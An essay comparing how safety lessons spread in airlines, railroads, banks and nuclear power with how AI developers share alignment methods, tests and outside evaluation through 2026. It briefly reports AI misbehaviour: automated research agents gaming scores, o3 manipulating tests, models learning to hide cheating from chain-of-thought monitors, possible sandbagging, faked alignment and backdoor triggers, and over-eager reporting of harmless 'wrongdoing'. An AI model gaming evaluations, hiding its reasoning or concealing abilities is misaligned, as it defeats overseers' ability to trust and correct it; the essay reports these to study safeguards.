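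This is the study's most relevant result for AI, but also one of its weakest. Haunschild and Sullivan measured industry experience by the miles all airlines had flown, not by other airlines' accidents. Miles accumulate every year, so the effect could instead come from better aircraft or stricter rules. The estimates are also suspiciously large. Among the complex airlines, doubling the industry's miles is associated with about two fewer events per 100,000 departures in one version of the model and about five fewer in another, but these airlines averaged only 2.8.

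The findings on an airline's own accidents are more reliable, because the three-year window avoids the worst problem with running totals and the main result is more about the kinds of causes than the number of failures. But the study relies on official reports, and investigators may have changed how they assign causes. Haunschild and Sullivan admit that a fall in recorded pilot errors may be partly because investigators became less inclined to blame pilots.

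Over a longer period, airlines clearly became safer. American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 and 3.8 in 1981–86, and Delta's rate fell from 10.9 to 1.6. Those rates fell by about 7% a year, halving roughly every nine years. Learning from accidents doesn't account for all of that improvement, and even the full rate of improvement would be slow for AI developers, who release new systems every few months.

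### When organisations look beyond their own accidents

Freight railroads provide a more direct test because Dahlin and Baum (2007) measured other companies' accidents. In *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, they studied the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They asked whether a railroad's costs depended on its own past operations and accidents or on those of other railroads, and whether this changed when its accident rate differed from its target.

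A railroad whose accident rate differed from its target benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads. One that was close to its target mostly refined what it already did. An AI developer that is satisfied with its safety record may therefore pay the least attention to what goes wrong elsewhere, even if its record is good only through luck.

The railroad study is also on the list of studies that might show learning where there is none. The industry also changed a lot in those years. Congress deregulated the railroads in 1980 and many of them merged, which makes it harder to tell what any one railroad learned from another's wreck.

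Banks can learn from companies that nearly failed as well as from those that did. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, studied American commercial banks and measured learning by whether a bank survived. Failures and near-failures in a bank's own geographic market improved its chances of survival more than those elsewhere, whether they happened to other banks or to thrifts, the savings institutions that compete with banks for deposits. Nearby events may be easier to notice or more relevant to a bank's own business.

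Banks that survive a local bank's failure have not necessarily become safer. They may do better simply because they have one competitor fewer and can take on its customers. A bank can also survive by making safer loans or by passing its risks on to somebody else. AI developers could similarly prefer lessons from neighbours, for instance by studying an incident at a company with similar models and ignoring one in another country.

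### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though no law required them to. *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, published in the industry magazine Reliabilityweb, credits the companies' chief executives, who thought they could better deal with the problems themselves.

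INPO sent inspectors to every plant. Many had run plants themselves, so they knew where operators cut corners and what to look for. INPO also collects performance figures from every reactor and calculates national averages, so an operator can see how far it is behind its peers. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees calls this "communitarian regulation" and argues that it worked surprisingly well. The title refers to how a bad accident at one plant could hurt all the operators.

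The owners of American reactors also had a financial stake in each other's safety, because the Price-Anderson Act made them share the cost of a large accident at any one reactor. The commentator Devanney, a critic of the official regulator, argues that the Act made them each other's insurers, but that they didn't realize this until the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but he says a plant that didn't belong would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

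Plant performance improved a great deal. According to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the official regulator, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of the power it could have and had six automatic scrams, or emergency reactor shutdowns, a year. PNNL, a US government laboratory, reports that by INPO's own figures, unplanned automatic scrams fell from 7.3 per plant in 1980 to almost none in 1997. Over the same period, the share of its maximum output that a plant was able to supply rose by nearly 20 percentage points, to 81.6%.

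These figures measure how smoothly plants ran, and only indirectly how safe they were. A scram often means that something has gone wrong, but it is also how the safety system is meant to respond. An operator who knows that outsiders count shutdowns may hesitate to shut down. In September 1989 INPO's own president wrote to the NRC that too much emphasis on figures such as scrams could lead staff to adopt unsafe practices.

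It is also hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. INPO inspected every American plant, so there are no similar uninspected plants to compare them with. The government's treatment of the industry was changing too. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that breaking up the friendly political and regulatory arrangements the industry had enjoyed since 1954 made American plants safer. Peer pressure and a tougher regulator may both have helped, and each may have made the other more effective.

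*A limit to improvement?* (Nuclear Engineering International, 2000) reported that by May 2000 the international figures for shutdowns, radiation exposure and waste had begun to level off after years of improvement. Further large gains, according to the magazine, would take creative thinking. The earlier learning curve would lead us to expect this slowdown, since each doubling of experience takes longer than the last.

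### Fewer accidents, but very large ones

The worldwide record looks less reassuring. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts nuclear incidents from 1957 onwards. There were about 0.55 a year while the industry was small, 3.6 a year between Three Mile Island and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and slightly more than 2 a year after that. The early rise comes partly from the growing number of reactors. The later fall is more encouraging, because there were more reactors after Chernobyl than before it.

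Counting accidents gives a minor leak the same weight as a meltdown. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) examines the size of nuclear accidents, measured in dollars of damage and in radiation released. In its simplest description, the chance that an accident causes more than x dollars of damage is proportional to x^(−0.4). Damage above ten times a given amount is therefore about 40% as likely as damage above that amount, and damage above a hundred times the amount is still about 16% as likely.

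With a distribution like this, the largest accident can account for around 60% of all the damage. In that case, an industry that prevented every other accident would have an almost perfect safety record but would avoid only about 40% of the harm.

The largest accidents appear to be even worse than this distribution predicts. The paper calls them "dragon kings", extreme events with a cause of their own, and suggests that a radiation release can turn into a runaway disaster once it passes some threshold. Statistics on so few huge accidents are uncertain, and the paper's tests lose power when they include the 20 largest. But if the paper is right, operators could get steadily better at preventing ordinary accidents while learning little about the kind that causes most of the damage.

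The same could happen in AI. Developers will see many small failures, such as a model deleting the wrong files, and can learn to prevent them. A drop in small failures would be good evidence of a lower chance of failure per attempt only if catastrophic failures had similar causes. The nuclear record is also a reason to be careful with companies' own estimates of risk. According to the paper, the nuclear industry consistently claims a much lower risk than past accidents imply.

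### When a near miss is reassuring

In *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010), Desai advises leaders to analyse small failures and near misses without stigmatising the people involved and to encourage everyone to share what they know.

However, people often draw the wrong conclusion from a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that managers judge an event by its outcome, so if nothing bad happened, they count it as a success and feel safer. In one of their experiments, two groups saw the same failure data before making a risky decision, but only one group read about earlier near misses. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the statistical risk they could calculate, and a near miss can lower the first without changing the second.

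A few harmless breaches by an AI system, like a run of safe attempts, are weak evidence that the danger is low. They show that the system can get past its controls, so they should make the developer more worried rather than reassure it because they did no harm.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) finds that people underestimate later dangers and take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Other near misses push people to act, and the paper recommends communicating the risk differently for each type. An incident report that ends with "no customer data was lost" could therefore make readers complacent. It would help to add what prevented the loss, and whether that was a safeguard or luck.

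This especially hinders learning between developers. A company that reads about a rival's near miss has even less reason to be alarmed than the rival, because its own staff were not frightened by it and the published account may focus on the safeguards that held. Reporting more near misses is useful only if somebody explains how close each one came to being an accident.

### The conditions for learning, and which of them AI has

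These industries had several advantages that made learning easier, and AI developers share only some of them.

The accidents that airlines, launch companies and nuclear plants learned from were survivable. The AI agent incidents of 2026 were also survivable, and developers could still investigate and make changes afterward, but the worst AI catastrophes would not be.

Somebody other than the company investigated. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board looks into airline accidents and publishes what it finds, using the same definition of an accident for every airline. Dahlin and Baum, in *My Accident or Yours?*, describe four ways in which railroads learn from failures:

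- They analyse their own accidents.
- They imitate what other railroads did after theirs.
- They adopt the recommendations of an outside agency that has investigated a particular accident.
- They obey new rules that regulators make after an outside agency has found a pattern across many accidents.

Two of the four need an outside agency, and those two spread lessons to every company, including any that weren't paying attention. AI mostly lacks such agencies. Developers usually investigate their own failures, and outsiders often depend on the company for access. AI also has no agreed unit for calculating incident rates, as aviation has with departures, so it is hard to tell whether ten incidents this year are better or worse than five last year.

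Technology in these industries changed slowly enough for lessons to remain useful. Even so, Haunschild and Sullivan got their best results when they gave an accident two thirds of its full weight after a second year, one third after a third year, and none after that. AI developers replace their models every few months, but some lessons about the systems around a model will outlast it. Passwords, network connections and test environments are ordinary computing, and a fix for one model's test environment should also work for the next model's. But a lesson about why a particular model deceived its testers may not apply to its successor.

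Finally, regulators and insurers could make lagging airlines and nuclear operators comply. An airline needs permission to fly, and a nuclear operator that ignored the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) risked trouble with its insurer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Some AI laws are binding, but American developers do not need a licence to train a frontier model, and no insurer can stop them. Industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum bring rivals together as INPO did, but they have less power over their members.

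American electricity companies in the 1980s also mostly sold power in separate areas, so an engineer who inspected another company's plant was not helping a competitor. AI companies compete for the same customers and have more to lose by admitting a failure. Airlines compete fiercely too, but the law requires them to report accidents, so no airline can gain an advantage over an honest rival by keeping quiet about a crash.

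## How RLHF and later alignment methods spread between developers

AI developers adopt each other's methods, even though they have no accident investigator whose findings reach all of them. The best-documented case is RLHF, which went from an experiment with simulated robots in 2017 to a routine step in building chatbots about six years later.

### From simulated robots to chatbots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a system's behaviour and asked which was better. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of these comparisons. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the systems did. Earlier researchers had tried the same basic approach on simpler tasks. The team included people from OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so two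 rivals had the method from the start.

OpenAI then applied the method to language models. In September 2019 it published work on training models to continue text in a given style and to summarise, and a year later it published a better summariser. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the same method to train GPT-3, its large model from 2020, to do what users asked. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

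Other developers soon published their own versions. Anthropic described an assistant trained with RLHF in April 2022, and DeepMind followed in September with a research chatbot called Sparrow. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 with downloadable weights and a detailed account of its RLHF training. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes RLHF as a default ingredient in training many language models.

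| Date | Step | Months since the 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind researchers publish the method for games and simulated robots | 0 |
| September 2019 | OpenAI applies it to language models | 27 |
| September 2020 | OpenAI publishes its improved summariser | 39 |
| January 2022 | OpenAI makes InstructGPT its default for customers | 55 |
| April 2022 | Anthropic describes its assistant | 58 |
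| September 2022 | DeepMind describes Sparrow | 63 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 65 |
| July 2023 | Meta releases Llama 2 | 73 |

OpenAI took 55 months to go from the first paper to a default product. Anthropic published its own assistant 3 months after that product, DeepMind 8 months after it, and Meta 18 months after it.

These lags are approximate. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) mentions in a footnote that the deployed models used a slightly different training method from the published one. An earlier version, available to customers from January 2021, was trained only on answers that people wrote, without the comparisons that define RLHF. If we count from ChatGPT's release instead, Meta's lag was only 8 months. Anthropic and DeepMind had already published by then, but about research systems rather than products.

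Meta's case also shows that a follower can gain a capability before it adopts the matching safety practice. In May 2022 Meta gave researchers access to OPT-175B, a model it described as comparable to GPT-3. Llama 2 followed 14 months later. Neither system could have caused a catastrophe.

### How the method works

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three steps:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This took about 13,000 requests.
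2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, for about 33,000 requests. A second model, called the reward model, learned to predict which answer people would prefer.
3. The first model answered another 31,000 requests. The reward model scored each answer, and further training made high-scoring answers more likely.

The second step uses a formula from the 2017 paper. If the reward model gives answer A a score of a and answer B a score of b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is e^a / (e^a + e^b). A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and three points means 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's actual choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings that predict who will win a chess game.

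Once the reward model works, it can score far more answers than people could read. But it only approximates the raters' preferences, so the main model may learn to give answers that score well even though the raters would not rate them highly. In the robot and game experiments, collecting new comparisons during training helped prevent this.

### Why rivals adopted it

Published papers described RLHF in enough detail for rivals to build their own versions. The additional training also required little computing power and data, less than 2% of what GPT-3's original training used, according to OpenAI.

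RLHF also made a much better product. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, or weights, to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. A company that didn't use RLHF would have had to build a far larger model to satisfy the same customers.

The safety gains were smaller and less even. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time on tasks where it should only use information from the request, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it wasn't significantly less biased. OpenAI also found no significant improvement in how often the model produced sexual or violent content or denigrated protected groups, though both models rarely did so on customers'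 requests. OpenAI warned that a model that follows instructions better may also be easier to misuse.

OpenAI's first attempts at RLHF on GPT-3 made the model worse at some academic tasks, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. It reduced the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data into the last step of training. In its announcement, the company pointed out that developers are less likely to adopt alignment methods that make models worse at things people care about.

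Staff who changed employers also spread the method. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown worked on the 2017 paper and later co-founded Anthropic. Jan Leike was at DeepMind in 2017, helped lead the InstructGPT team at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving started OpenAI's larger effort to apply RLHF to language models in 2018 and later left for DeepMind. Because some of the people at Anthropic had helped to invent RLHF, the company's three-month lag doesn't show that an outsider could learn the method from a paper that quickly.

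Meta is better evidence of learning between companies because it had less of this shared history. It was also the slowest of the three.

### Whether RLHF mainly helped companies sell AI

The spread of RLHF doesn't show that safety methods usually spread quickly. Researchers can document its history well partly because it succeeded commercially, and they rarely write the history of a safety method that one company tried and its rivals ignored.

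Some critics go further and argue that RLHF did more to speed up AI than to make it safe. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites it as an example of work that is hard to classify as either safety or capability research. RLHF began as an alignment technique, but it made chatbots profitable, and the profits paid for more capable models.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI until the start of 2021, defended the work in 2023, arguing that researchers needed a basic method before they could work productively on harder problems. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use many of the same parts. He also thought companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially, and that simpler training on good example conversations would have had nearly the same effect. His rough guess was that his work on RLHF and early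 language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same people, no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system in the year and a half after GPT-3. The critic estimated that ChatGPT added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano gave more of the credit to the free, simple chat interface and to improvements in the underlying model.

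Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. They eventually agreed that $10 billion might be 2% to 5% of a year's total investment, broadly defined. Christiano thought ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, and the critic thought 8 to 16 weeks. None of these figures come from measurements. Both also worried that ChatGPT's success drew more people and companies into the field, which increases the number of attempts. The estimates in weeks don't include this effect.

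If Christiano is right that cruder methods would have worked nearly as well, RLHF also deserves less credit for making chatbots safer, since developers would have got most of the same benefit without it. If the critic is right, RLHF spread because it was essential to the product. On either view, developers adopted it mainly for its commercial value, so they might not adopt a safety method that lacks such value.

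### Methods with less commercial pull

*Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic published in December 2022, describes a method that replaces some human raters with an AI model. The model rates answers against a written list of principles, and its ratings then train the system in much the same way as human ones. This costs less than paying people and spares them from reading disturbing material. Two years later, DeepSeek reported that it had used the approach to train its V3 model, with the model's own votes as feedback. DeepSeek credited the approach with better results on open-ended questions, so the company may have adopted it more for quality than for safety. Researchers at Google tested AI feedback in 2023, but that doesn't prove that Google trains its products this way. According to Dung and Mai, it isn't publicly known whether OpenAI trains its models on AI feedback.

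No public evidence shows that any developer besides OpenAI uses deliberative alignment or a similar method, though some may do so without announcing it. OpenAI published the method in December 2024 for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It teaches a model the text of OpenAI's safety rules and trains it to work through the relevant ones before it responds.

Classifiers that screen for weapons-related requests have spread further, although most customers get no benefit from them and occasionally have a harmless question blocked. A classifier is a separate model that reads requests and answers and stops those that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic published its version in January 2025 and deployed it with Claude Opus 4 in May. OpenAI used classifiers for dangerous biology in ChatGPT agent in July, and in August xAI described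 filters for biological and chemical weapons in its documentation for Grok 4.

Those lags of two and three months may not reflect fast learning. OpenAI already had content filters on its service in January 2022. It added the biological safeguards after deciding, as a precaution, to treat ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology. Anthropic had made a similar decision about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier, so OpenAI may have been responding to the same danger rather than following Anthropic's example.

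The last method is to keep a reasoning model's written steps, known as its *chain of thought*, out of the training signal, so that training rewards or penalises only the final answer and actions. The chain of thought sometimes reveals that a model plans to cheat. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that penalising such thoughts in training could teach a model to keep cheating and stop writing about it. A few months later, researchers from several companies jointly warned that developers could lose this source of evidence.

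OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had not directly trained the chain of thought of its open-weight model gpt-oss. It is harder to show that its rivals follow the same rule. Anthropic considers it critical that people can continue to monitor future models, but this goal doesn't establish how it trains Claude. Signing a joint warning doesn't commit a company to anything. Outsiders can test whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but they can't see which parts of its output earned a reward during training.

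So rivals are known to use two of these four methods. DeepSeek adopted one at least partly to improve quality, and the companies that adopted the other may not have learned it from Anthropic.

### What developers keep to themselves

Developers can't adopt a method they haven't heard of. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that the company does a lot of practical safety work but doesn't publish most of it. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects his account and others from current and former staff, which don't all agree. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, says the company publishes most of its research on existential risk. Steven Adler, a former employee, says he met resistance on several projects that drew attention to that risk. A former policy researcher at the company found it much harder to publish work that described a problem without offering a solution.

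Google DeepMind has slowed publication of its research. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing. The embargo doesn't specifically target safety research, but if it covers a safety method, a developer six months behind could lose all the time it would have had to learn the method before needing it.

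A leading researcher at Anthropic said that staff are generally very free to publish, but that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Some of what companies don't publish spreads through informal contact. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff said that breakthroughs tend to spread by word of mouth, which mostly helps laboratories in the same city.

Much of the secrecy probably exists because researchers are busy and many useful improvements are too minor for a paper. Developers also have good reasons to withhold some work, such as instructions for getting around a released model's safeguards. The essay is more speculative about commercial motives. A company might want to be the only safe supplier when regulations tighten, or it might hide a method it considers too expensive to avoid criticism for not using it.

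In a study of self-driving car companies, people in the industry told researchers that they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and that this was one reason they didn't share crash data. Regulators can keep an unsafe car off the road, so safety knowledge is worth a lot of money to these companies. If governments made AI safety a condition of doing business, AI developers would have more reason to adopt good methods, but also more reason to hide their own.

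Some methods are public but hard to transfer. Deliberative alignment needs a detailed set of written rules and a model that reasons well. Classifiers that block help with weapons need control over all of a model's inputs and outputs, so they can't protect a model that people download and run on their own computers. RLHF changes the model's weights, so its effects remain in a downloaded copy, though whoever downloads it can train them away.

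### When everyone shares the same flaw

Developers usually combine several methods in the hope that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai calculate that if ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail in the same situations, the chance is 10%, and nine of them add no protection.

Safeguards that share only some weaknesses still lose most of the benefit of being combined. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and situations that defeat both arise 8% of the time, both will fail about 8% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

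Dung and Mai compare seven alignment methods and ask which of seven general conditions could make each one fail. RLHF, AI feedback of the constitutional kind and *weak-to-strong generalisation*, which trains a strong model on the judgements of a weaker one, share almost all of their weaknesses. All three could fail if:

- the system becomes too capable for its evaluators, or improves too suddenly;
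- it learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developer's aims;
- later training on a narrow task makes it misbehave much more widely, as happened in an experiment that trained models to write insecure code;
- judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing one;
- the good behaviour it learned in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

The alignment methods that share the most weaknesses are also the cheapest to add to an existing model. Those that share the fewest would require developers to build their systems quite differently, and probably to accept worse performance. So the features that help a method spread, such as low cost and a good fit with existing training methods, also make it likely to fail in the same situations as the others. A developer that adds AI feedback to RLHF therefore gets less extra protection than having two methods suggests.

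Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they describe it as exploratory. They chose the methods and the conditions, and a condition that could defeat two methods wouldn't necessarily defeat both at once. However, a 2024 experiment gives their analysis some support. Researchers gave a model a hidden trigger that made it misbehave. RLHF, training on good examples and training against deliberate attacks did not reliably remove the behaviour, even in combination.

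Dung and Mai would like developers to combine methods with different weaknesses. For example, debate could expose a system that only pretends to be aligned, while *representation engineering* finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Together, these two methods would cover nearly every condition on the list, but as far as Dung and Mai know, nobody has built debate into a leading model.

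### Fixes that an AI system finds

Anthropic has begun testing whether AI systems can develop alignment methods themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a test of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards).

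Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes and saw the model's scores on three to five tests. They could read each other's results and try again. The small models came from Alibaba, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, so the study directly tested whether fixes work on other developers' models.

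The researchers measured how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score each method closed. A method that raised a score from 40% to 70%, for example, would have closed half the gap. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents never saw, and the improvements held up on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another run, the agents reduced all ten problems at once in two much larger models from the Chinese developers Zhipu and Alibaba.

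The agents also outscored 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The comparison favors the agents because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the humans couldn't see their results and try again. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest either. The cost difference is more certain, since an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

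The fixes had side effects. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general abilities, but their tests were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop could be partly due to chance, but the consistency across all ten suggests a real effect. Following instructions is what made RLHF so attractive to customers, so companies may not want a fix that weakens it.

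Other developers can use much of this work. Anthropic has released the software that runs the agents so that others can use it to align their own models. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already released an agent that repairs safety failures with little human help, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published the code for an earlier group of automated researchers. The agents in the August study had to write a short paper on each method before testing it, which makes the methods easier to check and copy. Nearly all the methods trained the small model on its own answers and simple rules, so developers can use them without a stronger model.

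The agents in the August study ran on Claude, so a rival that wanted to find new methods in the same way, with comparable results, would have to use Anthropic's model or a similarly capable one of its own. The weaker developers that most need cheap fixes are the least likely to have such a model. They would depend on a competitor for access, and any blind spots Claude has as a researcher could end up in their models too.

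The agents already tend to propose similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published technique, and on power-seeking, 95% used training on pairs of better and worse answers, which is closely related to RLHF. If many developers ran the same software, they could all arrive at the same method and share the weaknesses that Dung and Mai describe. When the researchers required more original proposals, the agents produced them without losing any performance on the tests they were optimising for. In a separate simulated audit, the more original method did much better on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy.

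The researchers also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, usually by retraining the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but a developer that borrows the software has to check the agents' work too.

In the study's most realistic test, run inside Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Its best attempt scored 65% on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That attempt used about 2,400 training examples, while Meta had used over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2.

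That is a promising result for a developer with little money for safety, though the two numbers aren't fully comparable. Llama 2 started without the initial alignment training that the Opus version had already received, and Meta was trying to build a generally good assistant rather than pass one audit. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive long additional training on other tasks, which a frontier developer would normally do before release. The agents can only work on failures that somebody already knows how to measure, so a rival that borrows their fixes gets no protection from failures nobody has seen yet.

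## How testing practices spread between developers

A test of an AI model is easier to copy than a training method because most of the test is software. To find out whether its model can break into computers, a developer needs a set of hacking tasks, a program that lets the model work on them, and a way to score the results. If a rival has published these, the developer can run the test within days. But published code rarely shows how hard the rival's testers worked to bring out the model's best performance, and almost never shows which score would have stopped a release, so this information tends to get lost when another company copies the test.

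### Shared software

In May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free software framework for testing language models. A test in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model works on each task, and a "scorer" that marks the result. For example, a solver can let the model run commands on an isolated computer until it finishes or runs out of attempts. These parts are separate from the model, so a tester can run the same test on Claude and then on GPT by changing little more than the model's name.

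A public library for Inspect holds more than 100 tests. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind added tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and reason about its own situation. Any rival could run them the same day, though this doesn't show that one did. The best-documented users of Inspect are outside evaluators. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, announced in 2024 that it was adopting Inspect, and METR later moved its tests of task length to it. Both test models from several companies, so a common format saves them from rebuilding each test for each developer.

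Anthropic released a different kind of tool, Petri, in October 2025. It works like this:

1. A tester describes a situation in a few sentences, such as a model discovering fraud at the company where it works.
2. An AI model called the auditor plays the user, invents the emails and tools the situation needs, and talks with the model under test over many turns.
3. Another AI model, the judge, reads the conversation and scores it for behaviour such as deception, flattery and seeking power.

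Anthropic first tried its testing tool Petri on 14 models from several developers, using 111 situations. This doesn't show that the other developers use Petri themselves. The UK AI Security Institute used an early version in its own tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the tool has spread at least from a company to a government evaluator.

Petri's auditor and judge can make mistakes, and anyone who adopts the tool will be exposed to the same mistakes. Anthropic's first trial also found that models sometimes tried to report "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as a company putting sugar in sweets. The models may have been reacting to the story's structure more than to any harm in it. A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested.

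Developers still do most of their testing with their own methods. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes separate in-house frameworks at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. She also reports on a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argues that single questions and refusal rates can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Petri tests for this, but a developer that only counts refusals would need to change what it measures as well as install the software.

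### Evaluators who test several companies' models

An outside evaluator can carry know-how that published code leaves out from one developer to another, because the same people choose the settings and interpret the results at each company. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before and after release. The agreements are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

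The same few organisations test models from different developers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit, OpenAI listed the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs as outside testers, and said that assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. For GPT-5, outside testers looked at deception, hacking, laboratory planning and the ability to work alone for long periods. METR has also estimated time horizons for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore compare their models on a test that neither of them designed or ran.

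Even a single evaluator doesn't always test models equally thoroughly. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had less time to test o3 than earlier models and expected that more work on drawing out its abilities would have produced higher scores. METR also caught o3 manipulating tests to get better results. The Decoder reports that METR considered conventional test set-ups inadequate for reliably detecting such behaviour, partly because a model could deliberately hide its abilities.

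Some evaluators now review a company's reasoning as well as its models. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, it received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. A reviewer with this access can see how a company ran a test and why it considered the result acceptable, which another developer would need to know to repeat the test properly.

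### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a great idea and said OpenAI would follow. The pledge spread in days, but putting it into practice took longer.

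Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, six days later. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. These give the company time to fix what assessors find before the findings are published, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

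Publication was the hardest point. On 13 October, Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what they cover.

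OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four evaluators. The main arrangements at the two companies are:

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to architecture or customer data; narrow redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
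| Anthropic | Accenture (Faculty) | Models, safeguards and alignment | Early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it can talk to |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring, especially in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
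| OpenAI | Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
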